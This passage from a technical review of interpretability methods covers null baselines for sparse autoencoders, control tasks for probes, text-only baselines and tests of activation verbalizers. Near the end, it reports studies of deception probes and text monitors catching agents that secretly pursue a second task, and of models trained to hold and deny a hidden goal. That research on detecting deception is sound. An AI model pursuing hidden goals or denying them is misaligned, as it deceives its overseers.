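Here r is the random starting direction and u is a direction perpendicular to it, which training can choose freely. The cosine similarity between d and u is 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can align with a feature much more closely than a random direction would. Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that it can't point directly at one, and calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is correct, but partial alignment may be enough for a good score.

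Their own results with tighter limits help to settle this. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95 shrank the learned part from 0.6 to 0.44 and 0.31. The causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68, and to 0.56 when the directions could not move at all. The sparse probing score went from 0.66 to 0.64 and 0.64, and was 0.67 with fixed directions. Causal editing therefore depends somewhat on learned directions, while sparse probing with a single latent hardly does, so the warning is much stronger for sparse probing.

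The trained SAEs were also usually better, though often only slightly. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen SAEs 30 times on each metric, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, the significance tests could easily miss a small difference.

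The interpretability test had GPT-4o-mini write and score descriptions of 200 latents from each SAE. The soft-frozen decoder again came close to the trained SAE. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

### What an untrained network still contains

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) responded to the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper in a March 2025 update to *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs. They report that SAEs on the trained Pythia-1B generally scored significantly higher than SAEs on a randomly initialized copy. The exception was a test that disables selected latents and measures how much the accuracy of probes drops. Probes on the untrained network start from a lower accuracy, so their accuracy has less room to drop. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that most of their metrics are meant for comparing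 SAEs on the same model. Their result shows that some metrics do separate trained from untrained networks, but it does not validate the average fuzzing score, which has to pass the same test itself.

Another reply is that an untrained network is a poor example of a place with nothing to find. Its input is language, in which each word is rare and carries meaning. Suppose that an input vector x is a sparse combination of features, with their strengths in z and their directions in the columns of D. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives:

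x = Dz, so Wx = (WD)z

The output is the same sparse combination with new directions, so an SAE may still find it. Heap and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results. In toy experiments, they also found that random networks can make data look sparser than it was, even when the input is Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect matters more. In their control, scores fell to chance once the same word no longer had the same vector, which shows that consistent input is essential.

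Researchers had seen the single-word latents before. In a 2023 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in a one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to one token, such as "span" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, which the researchers could not make sense of. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides. They based this on reading the latents, which is harder to do for larger models with hundreds of thousands of latents.

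In early SAE work from 2023, researchers also compared latents with single neurons, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. All of these comparisons used the trained network. They could show that an SAE finds more readable directions than these baselines, but not whether the readability came from the network's training.

A simple ratio shows what follows from a failed null test:

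strength of evidence = P(score this high | learned structure) ÷ P(score this high | no learned structure)

A null baseline estimates the denominator of this fraction. If untrained networks reach the same score just as often, the ratio is about 1, and the score gives no reason to change one's mind in either direction. In particular, it does not show that the trained network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim this, and they cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless list the Heap result under "spurious features", the reading that the Heap paper's new title avoids. Passing the test shows that training affected the score, but a latent's description can still be wrong.

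### Ten thousand tests and a dead salmon

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that sparse probing scores are high partly because dictionaries are so large. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 latents for a difference between harmful and harmless requests and accepts every p-value below 0.05. If no latent responds to harmfulness, about 500 will pass by chance. If 100 latents do respond and the test detects 80 of them, about 495 others will pass by chance, and about 86% of the accepted latents will be false positives.

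The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false hit to at most 5%, but it will miss weaker effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits among the accepted results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ 10,000, and accepts the first k. A researcher can also select latents on one set of texts and test only those on another.

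In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found small regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar false findings and that correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy ones.

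The paper illustrates both kinds with a randomly initialized BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations correlated with the review's sentiment at p < 0.05, but these correlations were weak and, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction. A probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correction can't remove this result if the random network really preserves information about the words. The frozen SAEs may be similar, because a random direction in a trained network can carry real information about a concept, which it would still carry on new texts.

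For these harder cases, the paper compares the trained network with many randomized ones. The researcher runs the method on B randomized networks, counts how many score at least as high as the trained one, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of randomized networks scoring at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it is 0.0099.

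*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this to probes on the trained BERT, using 100 randomized copies. For sentiment, every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the randomized networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers do not lack grammatical information, since much of it is already present in the token embeddings. (Control tasks, which train a probe on arbitrary labels, address the separate question of how much the probe itself can learn.)

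This test is impractical with the Bonferroni correction, because a researcher would need almost 200,000 randomized networks to reach a p-value of 0.000005 for each of 10,000 latents. The researcher can instead record only the highest latent score in each network and compare the trained network's highest score with those of the randomized networks. This is a single test, so 20 randomized networks are enough.

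Shuffling labels or rotating the activations takes little computation, and neither requires retraining the network. An SAE, however, has to be trained again for each null. At 12 hours per run, 20 nulls would occupy one GPU for ten days. A single null run can't give a significant p-value, but it can show that the real and null scores are nearly the same.

According to the paper, null tests are a low bar because a method can pass them and still leave several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. Suppose that either of two components is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who removes one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Comparing the network with a random one would not correct this mistake, but removing both components together would. The paper argues that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists routinely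 do, does not solve the problem, because many incompatible explanations can remain even among the simplest. It recommends reporting all that fit, but exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses for later testing.

### Testing the score itself

A researcher can also keep the network and the method the same but corrupt the explanation, to see whether its score falls. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies this test to 18 ways of scoring a description of a neuron.

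Their starting example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One common score, which they call recall, is the share of activating pictures that fit the description. "Pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal". Another, precision, is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. "Pet" gets a perfect score again, but so does "dog". A third, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of pictures that both fit and activate by the number that do at least one. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

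Two tests generalize the example. The missing labels test deletes a random half of a neuron's correct labels, which imitates an overly narrow description. The extra labels test keeps the correct labels and adds an equal number of random ones, which imitates an overly broad description. The score should fall in both tests. The table gives the share of neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001, averaged over vision and language models.

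| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

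Most failures involve rare activation. Suppose a neuron responds to 5 of 10,000 inputs. A perfect description has an accuracy and an IoU of 1. If the description also wrongly marks five other inputs as activating the neuron, accuracy only falls to 0.9995, but IoU falls to 0.5. SAE latents activate rarely by design, so this problem particularly affects them.

The last row of the table matters most for auto-interpretability. To save money, researchers often score a description on a top-and-random sample, in which half of the passages activate the latent strongly and the rest are random. Suppose that a latent responds only to "Tuesday" and its description is "days of the week". If 2% of random passages mention another day, then in a sample of 100 the description is right for all 50 activating passages and 49 of the 50 random ones, so it scores 99%. But if all seven days are equally common, the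 latent does not activate on six of every seven mentions of a day. Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with a known function to measure how well each score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation achieved 0.88 on ordinary samples and 0.66 on top-and-random ones.

Sampling had already misled researchers in the 2023 comparison of SAE latents with other directions. In the residual stream of Pythia-70M, the latents scored no better on average than single coordinates of the vector. Some coordinates stayed high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. A description such as "numeric values" could distinguish these passages from random ones but did not predict which tokens within them had the highest activations. When the researchers scored the top passages and the random passages separately, the SAE latents scored higher than every alternative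 on both.

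## Separating what the probe learned from what the network holds

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect what the network represents or what the probe learned in training. Suppose a probe labels words' parts of speech with 97% accuracy. The network's vectors may encode whether each word is a noun or a verb. Or they may encode only which word it is, and the probe may have learned from its examples that "table" is usually a noun. If the vectors preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

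Researchers first addressed this by probing untrained networks. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), Zhang and Bowman found that probes tagged parts of speech almost as accurately from untrained recurrent networks as from trained ones. The trained networks gave clearly better results only when the probe had few training examples. Probes also identified words most accurately from the untrained networks, which suggests that the probes on those networks recognized words and memorized their tags. But this baseline changes the network and keeps the probe, so it does not measure how much the probe can memorize.

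### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the network and changed the task. Their procedure for parts of speech has four steps:

1. For each distinct word in the corpus, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "table" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
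3. Train a probe of the same design on the same vectors with these labels, and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from that of the probe with the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A probe can do well on this control task only by identifying each word and memorizing its arbitrary tag. The tag therefore has to stay fixed for each word. If each occurrence got a new random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and selectivity would equal the probe's accuracy on the real task minus chance.

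Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, an influential 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, on about 40,000 training sentences. With default settings, the results for a linear probe and for an MLP probe with one hidden layer were:

linear: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

MLP: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The MLP's extra 0.1 points of accuracy are weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe could memorize arbitrary tags for nearly all words. The control score measures how much a probe could memorize, and the linear probe may have memorized much less when trained on real labels. Subtracting the control score from the linear probe's accuracy therefore doesn't split that accuracy into 71.2 points of memory and 26.0 points of grammar.

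At the time, the most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which switches off a random share of its inputs and hidden units during training. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did not reliably help MLP probes, but shrinking the probe did.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
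| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the MLP's accuracy by 0.1 points, so nearly all of its capacity had been unnecessary. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, an MLP probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

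### Two layers change places

Several studies had ranked ELMo's first layer above its second for parts of speech because probes on the first were slightly more accurate. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer use word identity as a shortcut, because it is easier to read from a layer closer to the input.

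The same probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, nearly matching its accuracy on the second layer. Selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 20.6 on the untrained network.

These figures also expose a weakness in control tasks, which is that the score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task, but subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task from the first layer, 65.2% from the second and 75.7% from the untrained network. *Probing via Prompting* encountered the same problem with a method that uses a learned prompt to make a language model do the labelling. This prompting method reached 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the paper, although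 another test there had suggested the opposite.

### Information or ease of access

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be weak. For them, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A poor probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this definition, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the representation encoding the property. Pimentel and colleagues also note that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore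 penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

Processing data can't add information to it, so a sentence's vectors can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence produces different vectors, they also contain no less, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. Under this definition, a perfect probe would then measure a fact about English and nothing about the network.

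Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing each vector with a simpler one that ignores context. For English parts of speech, a context-free word vector reduced uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT's vector reduced it to 0.23. The difference of 0.16 bits is 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT's vectors were more informative about parts of speech in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, they were more informative in all 11, by at most 12%.

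Some of the gains for parts of speech were negative, which is impossible in theory, because the probes had limited data and could not extract everything the vectors contained. Real probes therefore measure ease of extraction as well as information, and ease of extraction is often what researchers care about. An encrypted letter, for example, contains the same information as the original but is harder to read. Pimentel and colleagues agreed that the field needed a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

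Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a way to measure it. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the vectors, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs:

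−log₂ p bits

Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.015 bits if the probability was 0.99. The total over all labels is the description length, which is shorter when the probe needs fewer examples to predict well.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with an MLP probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains the word vectors before ELMo adds any context.

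| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits, so the real tags were easier to learn. The table also helps with the dispute over ELMo's layers. Real parts of speech are easiest to read from layer 1, but arbitrary facts about words are also easier to read there than from layer 2, which is why selectivity favours layer 2. Layer 1 therefore suits a researcher who wants the most convenient layer for tagging, and layer 2 suits one who wants tagging to depend less on word identity.

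*Pareto Probing* (2020) takes a middle position by treating probing as a trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its simplicity. It argues that a researcher who considers only one of them can game it.

### Readable but unused

A network may not use a property even when a probe can easily read it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained some models on tasks that required a particular property, such as verb tense or whether the subject was singular, and others on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases, even when the models had learned their word vectors from scratch.

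*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) tests directly whether a model uses a property, by removing the property from the representation and observing whether the model's predictions change. To remove it, a researcher can train a linear probe, delete the directions it relies on, and repeat until new linear probes fail. Deleting directions may also do general damage, so the researcher needs to compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. The paper found that high probe accuracy did not imply that the model used the property to predict words.

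The repetition matters because several directions can carry the same property, so removing only one at a time can mislead here too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether the network needs a property.

### Control tasks in 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks and selectivity as standard practice. But it describes the labels only as random and leaves out that each word must have the same label every time it appears.

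The original method suits tasks in which a probe could score well by memorizing words. On other tasks it can produce strange selectivity scores. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) follows probes through the training of two language models. For two properties that depend mostly on sentence structure, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint, because probes predicted a random label for each word better than they predicted the real property. For properties of short word sequences, the training and test sets had no sequences in common, and the control probe did worse than predicting the mean. Subtracting its negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

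A better approach is to identify the likely shortcut and randomize the labels in a way that accounts for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. In one control, all states at a position share a random label. In another, the real labels are shuffled among states at the same position, so position alone gives the real probe no advantage over the control. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, with an average AUC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

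*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that word-based control tasks do not suit its character-counting probe, because character counting lacks the link between words and typical labels that makes memorization useful.

### Truth probes and the wording of a sentence

The most likely shortcut for a truth or deception probe is wording, because true and false answers in a dataset often differ in length, hedging or the number of negations. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) measured six such features in TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A classifier that used only these features, with no access to a language model, reached an accuracy of 0.689, or 0.625 without the negation count.

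Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applies a text-only control to four well-known probing studies. The "floor" is the score of a classifier that sees only simple features of the input, such as short sequences of characters or words. The "ceiling" is the best score that the full input allows, which Garg sets to 1 for these studies. The result is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

(probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

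One of the studies examined Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. A linear probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.74. But a classifier based on who had placed each disc, ignoring the rule that discs change colour, scored 0.80. The probe's normalized score is therefore (0.74 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe scored 0.99 and closed 92% of the gap. The network had therefore computed the colour changes, even though the first probe's results could not show this.

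| What the probe predicts | Text-only floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Location of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| A chatbot user's age, gender, education or status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The truth probe holds up well only because it was tested on a different kind of statement. On the number comparisons, the floor was 0.97–0.99, so a probe could score little higher. The New York probe could be reading borough names and street numbers. For user attributes, Garg concludes that the data can't settle the question. The conversations were role-played to reveal the attribute, so a text classifier does as well as the probe whether or not the model represents the user.

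Testing a probe on differently worded examples does not rule out every rival explanation. Suppose a model always gives the answer its instructions prescribe, and in the training data that answer is always true. A probe trained on that data could track either the truth or the prescribed answer, and testing it on more data of the same kind would not show which. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that telling them apart requires test cases in which they differ. The paper's probe, trained on labelled examples of such cases, recovered the truth with an AUC of 1.000 in the final layer of the paper's main model.

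The right strength for a text-only baseline depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model represents truth, the baseline should be a simple classifier, which shows how much can be predicted from the wording without any understanding. A large language model would be too strong, because it can often judge whether a statement is true just by reading it, and its success wouldn't count against the claim. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses simple classifiers as baselines for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79.1% of the time, while classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings were right about 62% of the time.

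A claim that activations reveal something hidden from an outside reader needs to be tested against the strongest reader available. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on 152,980 transcripts and compared them with text monitors, which are language models that read an AI agent's actions. In one test, where some agents secretly pursued a second task, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7% and the best text monitor had 97.7%. In another test, the AUCs were 98.0% and 97.6%.

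Hollinsworth and colleagues also built a test that no text monitor can pass. They used models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models deny the same goal in transcripts with the same structure, but only one denial is a lie. Their probe separated the two with an AUC of 99.5%, although they had trained it only on falsehoods that a reader could identify from the transcript.

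This is strong evidence that the probe used information absent from the text, but that information may also be available without reading the hidden layers. As another baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Across eight models with hidden goals, this check had a median AUC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The probes did have an advantage with the agents, where the best probe caught more of the secret actions than the models' own answers did at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

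### When a language model does the reading

Some newer methods replace the probe with a language model. A researcher inserts activations from a target model into a second model, the verbalizer, and asks it questions about them in plain English. The verbalizer is often a copy of the target. With these methods it is even harder to tell whether an answer comes from the activations, because the verbalizer was trained on much of the internet and may be able to answer without them.

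*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on questions from earlier work, such as questions about a country's currency. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an unmodified model. LIT trains the verbalizer and gives it the activations of every token. The control gave the same model the original text and the question, but no activations.

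| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average, even though Patchscopes got one attempt per layer and only one had to be correct. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text scored 0.82 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for LIT. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

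Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by training the target on biographies of invented people, which were not in the verbalizer's training data. Both methods scored 0.00 on all six invented attributes. The researchers also reversed the arrangement, so that only the verbalizer was trained on the biographies. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, because the target held no information about these people, but the scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.50.

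In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million varied examples and tested them on their own version of the invented people, with real attributes assigned at random. The prompt contained only a name, and only the target had learned the biographies. An untrained verbalizer scored about 5%, while trained ones scored about 14% on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Since the answers were not in the text, the trained verbalizers must have read something from the activations. They still missed most of what the targets had learned, since the open targets correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the same people when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simple prompting worked well for detecting hallucinations and that their method had no clear advantage there.

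*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses a stricter control. It forces models with different secret words to produce the same neutral reply to the same request, then gives the verbalizer the activations from that reply. Because the text is identical, any clue to the secret has to come from the activations.

Natural language autoencoders need similar controls. One model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), developers validate the released versions by explained variance. But a description that only repeated the input could help the second model rebuild the activation, because the network computed the activation from that input. A researcher could measure how much the description adds by training the second model on the input text alone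 and comparing the scores.

### Choosing a control

The right control depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe is not just memorizing words | Retrain it with a fixed random label for each word |
| The property is easy to read from this layer | Measure the description length |
| The network has worked out more than the wording gives away | Train a simple classifier on the text, and test both on differently worded data |
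| The probe tracks truth and not the expected answer | Test it on cases where the two differ |
| The activations reveal something that a reader of the text can't know | Compare with a strong language model that reads the text, or keep the text identical and vary the model |
| Reading the hidden layers is necessary | Ask the model and use the probabilities of its answers |
| The network uses the property | Remove it, check with a new probe that it is gone, and compare the effect with removing random directions |
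| A verbalizer reports what the target knows | Teach facts to the target alone, then to the verbalizer alone |

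## Comparing with the simplest method that does the job

A method can beat chance and still be unnecessary, because a simpler one works as well or better. An early example comes from research on image classifiers, where feature visualization was a popular way to explain a unit in the late 2010s. It starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the resulting images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw a set of images that strongly activated a unit, then guessed which of two new photographs would also activate it. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for chance.

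The researchers included the photographs only as a baseline. Finding them requires no optimization, since one can run the network on a collection of photographs and keep those with the highest activations. If the researchers had compared the synthetic images with chance alone, 82% would have looked like a success.

### Making the comparison fair

For a fair comparison, the simple method needs the same training examples, access to the network, and tuning effort as the new one. If one probe reads every token of a message and the other reads only the last, the first may score higher because of the extra tokens. Someone who has spent months on a new method has usually tried many versions of it, but may run the simple method only once, with default settings.

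Researchers should choose between versions using validation data and use the test data only for the final score. Suppose 20 probes are equally good, but their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points above the probes' true level on average. If a researcher compares that probe with a single plain one that is equally good, the new method will appear almost two points better.

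One dataset is rarely enough, because even a method that is worse on average will win on some datasets. A researcher who tests on many datasets can report how often a method wins and by how much, and readers can see whether the wins have anything in common.

### From the first SAEs to the first large comparisons

SAEs for language models attracted wide attention in October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*. At first, researchers mostly compared SAE features with neurons and other directions by how easy they were to describe. They rarely tested whether an SAE was the best tool for a task people already wanted done, such as detecting dangerous requests.

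In May 2024 Anthropic reported training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, responded the same day in *EIS XIII*. He praised the experiments but objected that Anthropic had shown selected examples and had not compared SAEs with existing ways to edit or steer a model. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE takes a lot of computation to train before it can be used. One reader defended Anthropic's priorities, arguing that outsiders could run the missing comparisons but could not test whether SAEs work on a model that large.

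A few comparisons appeared that autumn, each on a single task. In one, SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating facts about geography. In another, they were worse than existing methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons. Latents did better in others, including one where switching them off worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The first large comparisons came between January and March 2025, about sixteen months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

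### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose probing because it is useful in practice and they saw a reason SAEs might help. If a few latents correspond to the property being probed, a probe restricted to those latents has less chance to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. This should matter most when the data are scarce or flawed.

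They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, and whether one sentence implies another. Most experiments used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The plain methods were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, with ten settings for each. To build an SAE probe, they computed each latent's average activation on positive and negative examples, kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference between the two averages, and trained a logistic regression on those.

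Their main test imitates a practitioner with a set of tools, which they call a quiver of arrows. The practitioner tries every available method, keeps the one with the best validation score and uses it on new data. The value of SAE probes is then:

gain = test AUC with plain and SAE probes available − test AUC with only plain probes available

The gain from adding an SAE probe can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. A practitioner who picks the method with the higher validation score will choose the SAE probe and get 0.88 on test data instead of 0.90.

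With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested the conditions where they had expected SAEs to help.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
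| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with translated or altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, validation data are a poor guide to test data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They repeated the first three experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no overall advantage.

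Some choices in the study may have affected the margins. The researchers used layer 20 because plain probes did best there. With very few training examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. A practitioner would have no reason to do the same, so the toolkit test is least informative for the smallest training sets. But when the researchers compared the best SAE probe with the best plain one, without the toolkit, the SAE probe still did worse on average in all four conditions.

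A single latent identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. Its description mentioned living rooms and parlours, which suggested that it detected a concept. When the researchers gave the model the phrase in different languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. Its AUC fell on the translations because it was closer to a detector for an English phrase.

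### How the win rate rose from 2% to 20%

These results seemed to contradict an earlier one from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that SAE probes were slightly better than probes on plain activations at detecting text related to biological weapons. Both kinds of probe used the whole text through max-pooling, which takes the highest value of each latent, or each coordinate of the plain activations, across all tokens.

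The comparison used max-pooling for both latents and plain coordinates, but max-pooling suits latents much better. A latent that responds to viruses may be active at only one word, and the maximum preserves that response. With plain coordinates, the maximum of one may come from the third token and the maximum of the next from the fortieth, so the pooled vector combines values from different tokens and discards large negative values.

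Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect in steps. When all probes read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When they max-pooled the latents over all tokens and left the plain probe with the last token, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%. They then gave the plain side a suitable way of combining tokens:

score = a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + … + aₙ(xₙ·v)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, and v is the direction that indicates the property. The weights aₜ sum to one, and each token's weight increases with xₜ·q, where q is a second learned vector. The probe can therefore learn which tokens to weight most heavily as well as the direction v. When this option was available and each side used the version with the best validation score, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

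The table shows AUCs for four of the datasets. The SAE in these examples has about 408 active latents per token.

| Task | Plain, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Plain, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Is the post hateful? | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Does the tweet express sadness? | 0.710 | 0.672 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
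| Is the question about beliefs? | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

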